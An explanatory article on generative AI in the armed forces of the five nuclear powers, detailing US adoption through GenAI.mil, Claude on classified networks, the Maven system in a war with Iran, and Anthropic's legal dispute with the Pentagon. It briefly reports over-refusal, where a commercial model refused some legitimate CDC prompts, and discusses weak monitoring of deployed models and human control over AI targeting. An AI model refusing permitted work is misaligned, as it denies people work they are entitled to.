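# Generative AI in the armed forces of the five recognised nuclear powers

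## Generative AI, nuclear command and what counts as adoption

Generative AI is the kind of artificial intelligence whose models produce text, images, computer code or plans, as opposed to systems that only classify or detect. It reached a mass public with the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and armed forces soon began asking what they could do with it. Among them are the forces of the P5: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the five states that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. (Four more states have nuclear weapons today, but the treaty does not recognise them as such.)

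Two arguments recur in discussions of the P5 and generative AI. The first is that a state must build the technology into its forces before its adversaries do. The second is that governments' plans can be inferred from how seldom they mention generative AI in connection with nuclear weapons. Both arguments depend on the word "adoption", which people use for anything from a minister's speech to a working part of a missile-warning system.

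### How a language model writes

A large language model (LLM), the kind of generative model most militaries are now adopting, is trained to predict the next piece of text. Its developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A training program then checks which token came next and calculates a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows as p falls. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty slightly, then repeats the process with further stretches of text.

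Most current LLMs use a design called the transformer. Its "attention" mechanism gives more weight to the relevant parts of the input. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) compares this to a reader dwelling on the key phrases of a document. To write an answer, the model produces one token, the software adds it to the text, and the model predicts the next token from the longer text.

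Suppose an officer asks for a summary of naval movements, and the text so far reads "The submarine left port on". A date or weekday is overwhelmingly likely to come next. The model can supply one even if the documents it was given don't contain the answer, because the penalty formula rewards text that resembles what people write, whether or not it is true. People write true things often enough for the model to learn a great deal of correct information, but it produces correct and invented sentences by the same process, and both read equally well. A confident invention of this kind is usually called a hallucination.

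Developers can make hallucinations rarer by adding later rounds of training that reward correct answers, or by connecting the model to a store of documents and having it answer from search results. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from a US think tank, lists the second technique among the remedies. This technique helps most when the right document is in the store.

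Finding out why a model gave a particular answer is harder still. The largest models can have trillions of parameters, and Saltini judged in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (February 2025) that no technique could make such models interpretable without some loss of performance. Generative models are also harder to test than detectors. A detector picks from a short list of labels, so a tester can feed it ten thousand radar tracks and count the false alarms, but a summary of an intelligence report can go wrong in more ways than a tester can list beforehand, including by leaving something out.

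An AI agent is a generative model set up to carry out several steps with software tools, not only to answer a question. The model writes a command, such as a database search. A program runs the command and adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues from there. If the first search was wrong, the later steps build on its results.

### The older automation

Nuclear forces have relied on computers since the 1960s, but with software very different from generative AI. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to be able to strike back within minutes. *The impact of AI on strategic stability and nuclear risk* (2019), a volume of essays from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites the US Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which helped to plan how launch orders would travel. Both countries also automated missile targeting and guidance.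 As they moved towards launch on warning (firing back on evidence of incoming missiles, before they land), they also automated much of the handling of radar and satellite data, which gave leaders a little longer to decide.

Software of this kind follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, such as taking a particular step when a reading meets a particular condition. It is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output, so an engineer who knows the rules can predict what it will do. It performs poorly in situations the engineers did not foresee.

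Early-warning systems also fail. On 9 November 1979 screens at three US command posts showed a massive Soviet strike, because data from an exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the raw satellite and radar data, found no attack and cancelled the alert. On 3 June 1980 the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) telephoned the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 2.26 in the morning to report 220 incoming missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200 and a third cancelled the warning. Technicians traced the fault to a computer chip that cost less than a dollar. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook reflections off clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reported a false alarm, in large part because an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him.

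According to SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence, strategic stability and nuclear risk* (2020), experience like this made both governments reluctant to let machines assess an attack or order a launch. They allowed exceptions where people might be unable to act in time or at all, as with missile defence and the Soviet Perimeter system for retaliation.

Early-warning systems and LLMs both make mistakes, but in different ways. In 1980 the number of missiles on the displays kept changing, which was a clue that something was wrong. An LLM that misreads a report gives no such clue, because its mistakes appear in the same even prose as everything else. The Americans could also trace their errors to exercise data and a faulty chip, and address them, whereas an engineer looking for the cause of one false sentence among an LLM's billions of parameters has no obvious place to start.

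Using "AI" for both older rule-based software and generative AI causes much confusion. Saltini, like many specialists, counts the rule-based software as AI, and can therefore write that the nuclear-weapon states have already integrated AI into their nuclear command systems. That is correct, but it isn't evidence that they use generative AI there. Mishra and Reiner describe the AI in these systems up to 2025 as narrow, meaning that each tool does one bounded job. One of their examples is Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that combines data from more than 300 sensors into a single picture. They also write that militaries "often" apply language-processing software to communications in the nuclear setting, which would be much closer to an LLM. But they name no system or country there, and language processing is a far older and broader field than LLMs, so the remark is only weak evidence of LLM use.

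### The parts of nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, communications links and procedures a state uses to detect a nuclear attack and give nuclear orders.

The first part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is early warning. Radars, infrared sensors on satellites and underwater listening devices pick up a possible attack, and the warning system then has to alert someone and work out how many missiles are coming, from where and towards what targets. Decision support is software that gathers, summarises or ranks information and options for a person who then decides. In NC3 it may process signals, suggest courses of action or set out targeting options. Communications link all the other parts and have to survive both bombing and hacking. The last part is carrying out the order, from the message that reaches a submarine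 or silo to the launch, after which a missile can't be recalled.

One of the essays in SIPRI's 2019 volume compares the nuclear command system to a dumb-bell. One weight is detection and warning, the other is the response once leaders have decided, and machines already do much of the work in both. The bar between them is assessment and decision, which, as far as anyone outside knew in 2019, still relied on human judgement. Generative AI fits most naturally into this middle part, where older technology was little used, because it involves reading reports, weighing them and drafting options. LLMs are far better suited to this text-based work than to tracking a warhead.

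The five nuclear command systems differ. Britain keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times, so contact with submerged boats is especially important to it, while the United States also has to manage land-based missiles and bombers. All five states keep most of the details secret. Saltini also points out that software adjacent to NC3 can affect a nuclear crisis, for example by feeding information into NC3.

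### Five levels of adoption

"The army has adopted generative AI" could describe five quite different situations. In rising order of commitment they are:

1. Debate. Officials, officers or researchers discuss uses, plan them or study them. No military body is running a model for the purpose yet.
2. Trial. A military body runs a working model for a limited time, or with a limited group, to find out whether it is any good. The difference from debate is that something runs.
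3. General access. A large part of the staff can use the model as a standing service. The experiment is over, but use is still voluntary and commanders may have little idea what people do with it.
4. Operational use. Staff use the model's output in a real operation or in planning one. A mistake can now have consequences outside the office.
5. System integration. Engineers have built the model into a command, weapon or warning system, so that the normal procedure runs through it. An officer can ignore a chatbot, but taking out an integrated model means redesigning the system or falling back on another one.

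The levels are ordered by commitment, but a state need not go through them in sequence. A small headquarters might use a model in a real operation while the rest of the force has no access to one. A state's level can also differ by task. The same state can have reached general access for paperwork and still be at the debate stage for nuclear planning, and statements about a whole country's "level" usually hide this difference.

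The level does not measure danger either. Saltini proposes a separate scale for where AI enters NC3. Finding the best path for a message counts as low impact, analysing sensor data as moderate, suggesting courses of action in a crisis as high, and autonomous retaliation as very high. A fully integrated model that routes messages might worry people less than a trial of one that advises a general during a crisis. She also separately scores how much the software may do without a person.

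### What each kind of evidence can establish

An officer can ask a chatbot to summarise a report whether or not the armed forces have adopted generative AI. If the officer uses a public chatbot on a private phone, the armed forces have adopted nothing, and may well have a rule against it. If the defence ministry provides the chatbot to all its staff, this is general access. If the report concerns a live operation and the commander acts on the summary, this is operational use. An anecdote about one officer is therefore little evidence of adoption. A ministry's count of registered users is good evidence of general access but no evidence of operational use, because it doesn't show whether people are drafting leave requests or strike plans.

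It is not always clear whether a model that ranks targets for an analyst is generative. According to SIPRI, Project Maven, a US military programme, used deep neural networks to sort through data in the fight against the Islamic State group. Software that finds and scores vehicles in drone footage is a detector, whereas an LLM that reads a hundred reports and writes a ranked list with reasons is generative AI. Journalists often call both "AI targeting", so a report that uses only that term does not establish whether, or how far, a state has adopted generative AI.

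If the model turns out to be generative, the level of adoption depends on how its ranked list is used. It is a trial if the list is used in an exercise, operational use if it is used in a real campaign, and system integration if the targeting system takes it as standard input. The analyst's presence doesn't lower the level. There may well be a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot act until a person has made the choice, but that person is choosing from the options the model ranked near the top. People also vary in how readily they question AI. In tabletop exercises that Saltini's project ran, many participants preferred traditional systems to AI for early warning and data analysis, while younger participants in particular tended to trust the AI's output.

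A patent application is weak evidence of adoption. Applicants have to describe an invention but generally don't have to have built it, and institutes file patents for prestige and career reasons as well as for use. If a military research institute applies to patent an LLM that drafts battle plans, the application shows that people inside the military research system have worked on the idea, which counts as debate. Counting it as a trial would require evidence that a unit ran the system.

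A published tender is better evidence because it comes from the buyer. It can show what a military wants, and sometimes the budget and delivery date. But the buyer may cancel, no bidder may qualify, or the product may go unused after delivery. On its own, a tender for a new system establishes debate and an intention to buy. A contract award also identifies a supplier, and a record that a unit has received the software and begun testing it would establish a trial. A tender can establish more if the buyer asks for maintenance or more licences for a system it already has, since this is decent evidence that the earlier system exists and that somebody wants to keep it.

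In speeches, politicians and generals have reasons to exaggerate, such as impressing an adversary or justifying a budget, and other reasons to keep quiet. At a US Senate hearing in April 2023, Joe Manchin, who chaired the Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, said the country had to integrate key technologies "faster than they can", referring to potential adversaries. Executives from defence contractors agreed. *ChatGPT Sparks U.S. Debate Over Military Use of AI* (Klare and Rostampour, 2023) called the hearing a debate, which is also how it ranks on this scale. A speech can establish a higher level only if the speaker gives particulars, such as the model, the operation and the task, and even then it remains one interested party's claim until other evidence supports it.

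In 2025 US Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, told Congress that it saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning). Mishra and Reiner compare this with the 2018 US nuclear policy review, which did not mention AI directly, and conclude that integration is taking shape and gathering pace. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't show it, because the command was describing a plan and "AI/ML" covers far more than LLMs. Officials discuss the subject more openly in the later document, and that change belongs to the first level.

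At least one precedent shows how the fifth, integration, could be established for nuclear systems. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the military was still using 8-inch floppy disks to coordinate nuclear forces. The disks ran in the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which dated from 1963. Auditors had looked at the equipment and named a component, and the Defense Department confirmed the finding, explaining that the system still worked. This is about as good as public evidence of integration gets, but it concerned decades-old technology in the most open of the five states, and it came out because the auditors were reviewing ageing computers across the whole government. Technical documents, training manuals that tell staff to use the model at a given step, and budget lines for its upkeep could provide similar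 evidence for generative AI, but most such documents about NC3 are classified.

By these standards, the 2023 report that raised the nuclear question had firm evidence about opinions and much less about practice. The US State Department's arms control bureau funded the project behind it. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, commissioned four bibliographies on Chinese, French, Russian and British views of AI in nuclear decisions. For the United States, Saltini used open documents. The bibliographers presented their findings at one workshop. A second brought together experts from all five countries for tabletop exercises in which players responded to the belief that an adversary had put AI into its NC3 or was using AI-enhanced tools. This is a sensible way to learn what specialists in the five countries write and fear, but it cannot reveal what any government has installed. The report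 cites two articles, one about the United States and one about China, for its statement that the P5 were debating generative AI in military systems.

The American article, by Klare and Rostampour, does mention nuclear weapons. It describes a bill that members of Congress from both parties introduced in the same weeks as the Senate hearing, which would bar federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control. The bill was about autonomy, and the article does not present it as a measure specifically on generative AI.

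The European Leadership Network published the report on 13 November 2023. In it, Saltini wrote that the debate about generative AI in defence made no specific reference to nuclear weapons, and that this absence did not by itself show whether governments were planning to put such models into NC3. She called for a moratorium on integrating high-risk models, including LLMs, into the most sensitive parts of NC3.

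## The United States: from an office chatbot to wartime use

American defence and intelligence agencies have used a large language model since 2024. The model was Claude, from the San Francisco company Anthropic. From March 2025 the Department of Defense also used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. These dates come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between the company and the department, and neither side disputed them. (The department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, though only Congress can change its legal name. "The Pentagon" covers both.)

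In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon brought in more suppliers, signing agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for logistics, intelligence and "warfighting", as Biddle reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Prototype agreements are evidence of trials at most, and the $200 million was a maximum rather than the amount spent. General access followed in December through a website.

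### GenAI.mil

On 9 December 2025, a message reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on Pentagon computers, with a link to a government site. The launch was so sudden that at least one senior Army official wondered whether hackers were behind it. A memo from Pete Hegseth, the department's head, confirmed that the launch was genuine and said he expected everyone to log in to the new platform, GenAI.mil, and use AI every day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

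GenAI.mil started with one model, Google's Gemini. The Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). All three are cleared for sensitive unclassified information. The Pentagon expects staff to use ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling in travel forms.

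Use of the platform grew quickly. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that the department's AI users had grown from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. By the end of August the Pentagon put the figure at 1.7 million, more than half of its workforce of about 3 million.

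These numbers show widespread access, but not regular use. In April Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in Michael's directorate, counted 1.2 million "discrete users", which would include anyone who logged in only once. Michael described the 1.5 million as people "using AI every day", which is hard to believe because the platform had 1.2 million users of any kind two months earlier.

The figures for AI agents are less reliable. Glassman said that staff had built 100,000 of them in about two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that the platform had deployed "over 60,000" (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Perhaps Glassman counted every agent anyone had made and Stanley only those in service, but neither explained how they had counted. Stanley's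 examples include an agent that searches federal law and another that gives real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, where a confident but invented answer could do real harm.

Claims about time saved rest on anecdotes. Michael said the software could help staff finish a yearly report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Glassman described a short-handed team that used GenAI.mil for a report and called it their best in five years. Neither gave an error rate, so the value of the time saved is hard to judge. A report drafted in five hours might need another fifty hours of checking, or it might go to Congress with mistakes nobody caught.

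Glassman doubted that there would ever be "cold, hard metrics" for the overall gain, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with PCs. He is right that the total is hard to measure, but errors are easier to count. The Pentagon could check each statement in a sample of finished reports against the source documents and publish the result. On risk, Michael pointed to written policies and guardrails, and compared the platform to a web browser, which staff can also misuse. The comparison holds for misuse but not for hallucination, because a browser doesn't invent the content it displays. Michael also said that 50,000 people had signed up for training, which is about 3% of users.

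Users disagree about how useful it is. In September one official told DefenseScoop's reporter that staff could no longer bring in a product without running it through AI at least once. Another, who paid for Claude at home, said that work that took 20 minutes with it took four hours on government systems. This official couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes both without naming them. Either the tools for building agents hadn't reached everyone, or some staff didn't know they had them.

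### Hegseth's orders of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He wanted an "AI-first" force, called military AI a race, and judged that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". The unclassified text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but it refers to a classified annex.

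Hegseth set up seven projects and gave each six months to demonstrate something to a user. One, GenAI.mil, aims to give all three million staff access to models "at all classification levels". Another, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to running the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it). The others cover new ways of fighting with AI, simulation, turning technical intelligence into weapons, deterrence, and agents for office work.

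Several of the orders change officials' incentives. The newest models must reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and this became a main criterion for choosing suppliers. An office that refuses a request for data from the Pentagon's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. The Pentagon will decide which AI tools to keep funding mainly by their usage and their effect on missions. This is another reason to be wary of user counts, since a manager whose budget depends on usage has an incentive to raise them.

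Hegseth's most consequential order gave the acquisition office 180 days, until 8 July, to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. AI companies normally attach a usage policy, a list of things that customers agree not to do with the model. A supplier that signs a contract with the new wording can't forbid anything the law permits.

Orders are better evidence than speeches because subordinates are supposed to carry them out, but an order doesn't prove that anyone has done so. In December 2025 officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon join Gemini on GenAI.mil. Claude was never added, and ChatGPT and Grok took almost nine months, which suggests that a 30-day target was ambitious.

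### Claude on classified networks

For classified work, however, the Pentagon depended on Claude as its only frontier model (the usual term for the most capable models of the day). Michael later said that depending on one supplier was a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any supplier can fall behind.

Secret and top-secret work can't run on an ordinary commercial cloud, so the AI company supplies a finished model and the Pentagon or a contractor runs it in a separate cloud with no connections to other systems. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test a new model before anyone may use it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with answers written by people. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down once it is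 running, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

Anthropic's limits on military use were therefore only promises in a contract. By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but still ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon hadn't treated these limits as a danger, and had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

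There is also decent evidence that Claude was used in a real operation before the war with Iran. In a memo of 2 March 2026, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in "warfighting systems" while operations were under way. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed summary of the appeals court's opinion, the press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court concerned the 3 January raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael had reasons to make Anthropic look bad but no obvious reason to invent the use of Claude. This puts the United States at the fourth level, operational use, by the start of 2026, although no public evidence shows what Claude did in the raid.

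### The war with Iran

The United States went to war with Iran in February 2026, in what it called Operation Epic Fury. The military used much of its AI in the war through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that grew out of Project Maven. Maven combines satellite images, radar, ship trackers and classified intelligence in one interface, and uses computer vision to pick out possible targets. According to Stanley, more than 50,000 people use it, from forward units up to the president.

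Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had in a few weeks "enabled U.S. forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets". Stanley also said that targeting timelines had fallen "from days into seconds" and the time needed to synchronise targeting "from weeks to hours". These may be different steps, but Stanley didn't define either. The statement also doesn't separate generative models from the rest of Maven, and its examples of spotting objects in drone footage are about detectors. The 13,000 figure is therefore good evidence that the military used AI on a large scale in the war, but not that a language model chose any of the targets.

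Language models were in Maven, though. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok faster than both, which they could hardly have judged without using the models there. He also said that Maven's work had moved off Anthropic "months ago". President Trump had ordered agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products, but the Pentagon had six months to phase them out. US ships were firing missiles at Iran on 28 February, so Claude was almost certainly still in Maven when the war began.

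The best-documented generative use is in logistics. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, put data scientists in its operations centre, next to the officers running the war's supply lines. They produced about 33 apps in the first two weeks, as Vincent reported in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (2026). One picked out and summarised incoming State Department cables that might affect the command, such as those reporting that a country had restricted flights over its territory. Another summarised a day's aircraft and cargo data for the commander each morning, including how many movements were late. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said that the summary took about 15 seconds to produce and had previously taken four or five people hours.

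Samuelson didn't name the model, but software that answers questions and writes its own summaries of diplomatic cables is almost certainly an LLM. The commander received its output every morning during a war, which is operational use. If the software leaves out the one cable that closes an air route, the people who used to go through hundreds of pages may no longer be there to notice.

The public evidence on intelligence and planning is thinner. Stanley mentions new feeds of intercepted signals in Maven and faster sharing of logistics data, but again doesn't say which kind of AI handled them. On planning, Michael said AI could work out the best time to strike a target that people had already selected, based on the weather and the positions of American and allied forces. He said this would save resources and help keep units from hitting their own side. He was explaining what AI "could do",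 so his remarks don't establish that commanders planned strikes this way.

Accounts conflict on whether AI was used in targeting. Michael said in June that specialists drew up the target lists "independent of AI". But NBC News had reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the military was using Palantir's AI to identify possible targets for air strikes in Iran, and *The Washington Post* had reported that Maven was helping to rank them. Newswav, a news aggregator, relayed both reports. According to Lee's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026), Hegseth told senators that AI's advantages extended to "targeting cycles". Both accounts could be true if Maven proposes candidates and a separate group decides which of them go on the list, though "independent" would then overstate the separation.

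Congress has had trouble finding out how the military uses AI, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told the outlet that there was a human in the loop during strikes. Democrats wrote to Hegseth after a strike on a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab killed at least 175 people, most of them children. *The New York Times* had reported that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily found that US forces were responsible and that a targeting mistake was the cause. The letter asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had checked, according to Common Dreams. These questions do not establish that AI was involved, and the military made targeting mistakes long before it had AI.

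At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, critics argued that human approval may not amount to control, because people have less time to step in as AI takes on more of the work of identifying and recommending targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was most likely the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, with witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere. The commission's witness list includes no Pentagon official, so the closest thing to a reply is two earlier claims by officials, Michael's about target lists and Stanley's that Maven's tools "amplify human judgment".

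Stanley's numbers partly support the critics. To approve 13,000 targets in the 75 days between the first strikes and the testimony, the military would have had to average about 170 a day, and a ceasefire took up part of that time. Whether this left enough time for each target depends on how many people were checking and how carefully, and the Pentagon hasn't disclosed either.

### Anthropic's two limits

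The argument over Claude began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted it on GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From December, Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

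Amodei argued on technical grounds that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. His argument about surveillance had more to do with the law. He said AI can do things with data about Americans that lawmakers didn't consider when they wrote the existing rules, so a use could be lawful only because the law hasn't caught up. He also said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

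The Pentagon held that a contractor should not set limits beyond the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael, whose complaint was more practical, said that at a meeting in December Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to one of the limits, but only if the Pentagon called the company in real time to ask. No commander would want to depend on that call in the middle of an operation. Michael also warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and he treated the company's question about the earlier operation as a sign that it might. Anthropic attributed that episode to a misunderstanding, and the government doesn't dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon there was no objection to the use.

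I think the two sides were mostly arguing about who should fill gaps in the law.

 

The "any lawful use" standard leaves the limits to Congress, which has set few. One member told defence officials at a hearing that Congress had no "clear statutory framework" for AI in lethal operations, NOTUS reported. Anthropic wanted its own rules to apply until the law caught up, while the Pentagon thought a company had no right to set such rules.

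Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

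Civilian agencies cut off access within days, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, told its teams to pause work that used Claude. Yet on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the two designations in different courts. One law, section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national-security system. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism,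 and had denied it a proper chance to respond. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but could not impose measures this broad without a basis.

Lin relied heavily on the government's conduct, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before calling it a threat. Officials were also still discussing Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and according to news reports in April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

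Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found a similar argument persuasive and upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

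That designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. The majority read it to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. The judges also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI. They cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

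The two courts also drew different conclusions from how models work. Lin found it decisive that Anthropic can't alter a model once the Pentagon is running it. The appeals court answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use systems "trapped in amber". Both points are correct. A deployed model stays as it is, but under Hegseth's 30-day rule it will soon be replaced, and the Pentagon has to trust whoever trains the replacement. Testing each new version reduces the need for trust but doesn't remove it, because testers can't try every prompt. But this is true of every supplier, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

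Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive, subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that, under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) raises the same concern on behalf of technology companies. CCIA, a trade association, had backed Anthropic in court, so its alarm is unsurprising. But the concern is reasonable, because a supplier that has watched this happen will think hard before asking for limits of its own.

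Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the label under the 2018 law stands.

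### The other suppliers

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. *The Intercept*, an investigative news site, sued for the contracts and obtained an expanded version of the 2025 agreement, which includes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Developers train models to decline some requests, and this can get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The clause on refusal rates goes further than "any lawful use" because it would change how the model behaves as well as what the customer may ask of it.

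Whether OpenAI agreed to the clause is in dispute. The company told Biddle that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the final contract doesn't include it. But *The Intercept* had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper that both parties signed on 6 February shows OpenAI accepting a version with the same number. The government's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the language, so the clause is solid evidence of what the Pentagon wanted but weak evidence that the final contract included it.

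Meanwhile the Pentagon was taking Claude out of its systems. In early March its chief information officer gave all components 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

The slow removal is some of the best public evidence that the United States has reached the fifth level, system integration. If officers had only been consulting Claude in a separate window, the Pentagon could have cut off access in an afternoon, much as some civilian agencies did. Testing and approving each replacement probably caused some of the delay, but six months of work suggests that engineers had built the model into systems that people depended on. It remains unknown which of Maven's procedures depend on a language model.

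Integration is likely to go further. The Pentagon is turning Maven into a permanent programme with its own budget line, and US European Command has used it to replace its older shared picture of the battlefield. The same command is developing AI agents to support decisions, though Stanley doesn't say the project has moved beyond development. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon has requested close to $30 billion for supercomputers and other computing infrastructure. The plans include national centres of at least 100 megawatts each, where the Pentagon could itself train very large models on classified data.

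## China: tenders, patents and open-weight models

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes nothing like the Pentagon's user counts, and it faces no equivalent of the hearings and lawsuits that revealed so much about Claude. Outsiders rely on documents that the PLA and its suppliers release for other reasons, mainly tenders, patents and research papers. Many of these name the models the PLA wants, but very few show whether it went on to obtain or use them.

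### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation as a move from mechanisation (modern machinery and equipment) through informatisation (networks and data) to "intelligentization", the use of AI and other new technologies. They expect this to lead to "intelligentized warfare". *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), links the idea to a theory called system destruction warfare. Under this theory, the PLA would try to paralyse an enemy by striking the sensors, communications and command posts that hold its forces together. The PLA would have to find these targets in a mass of data and act quickly, and it hopes AI will help with both.

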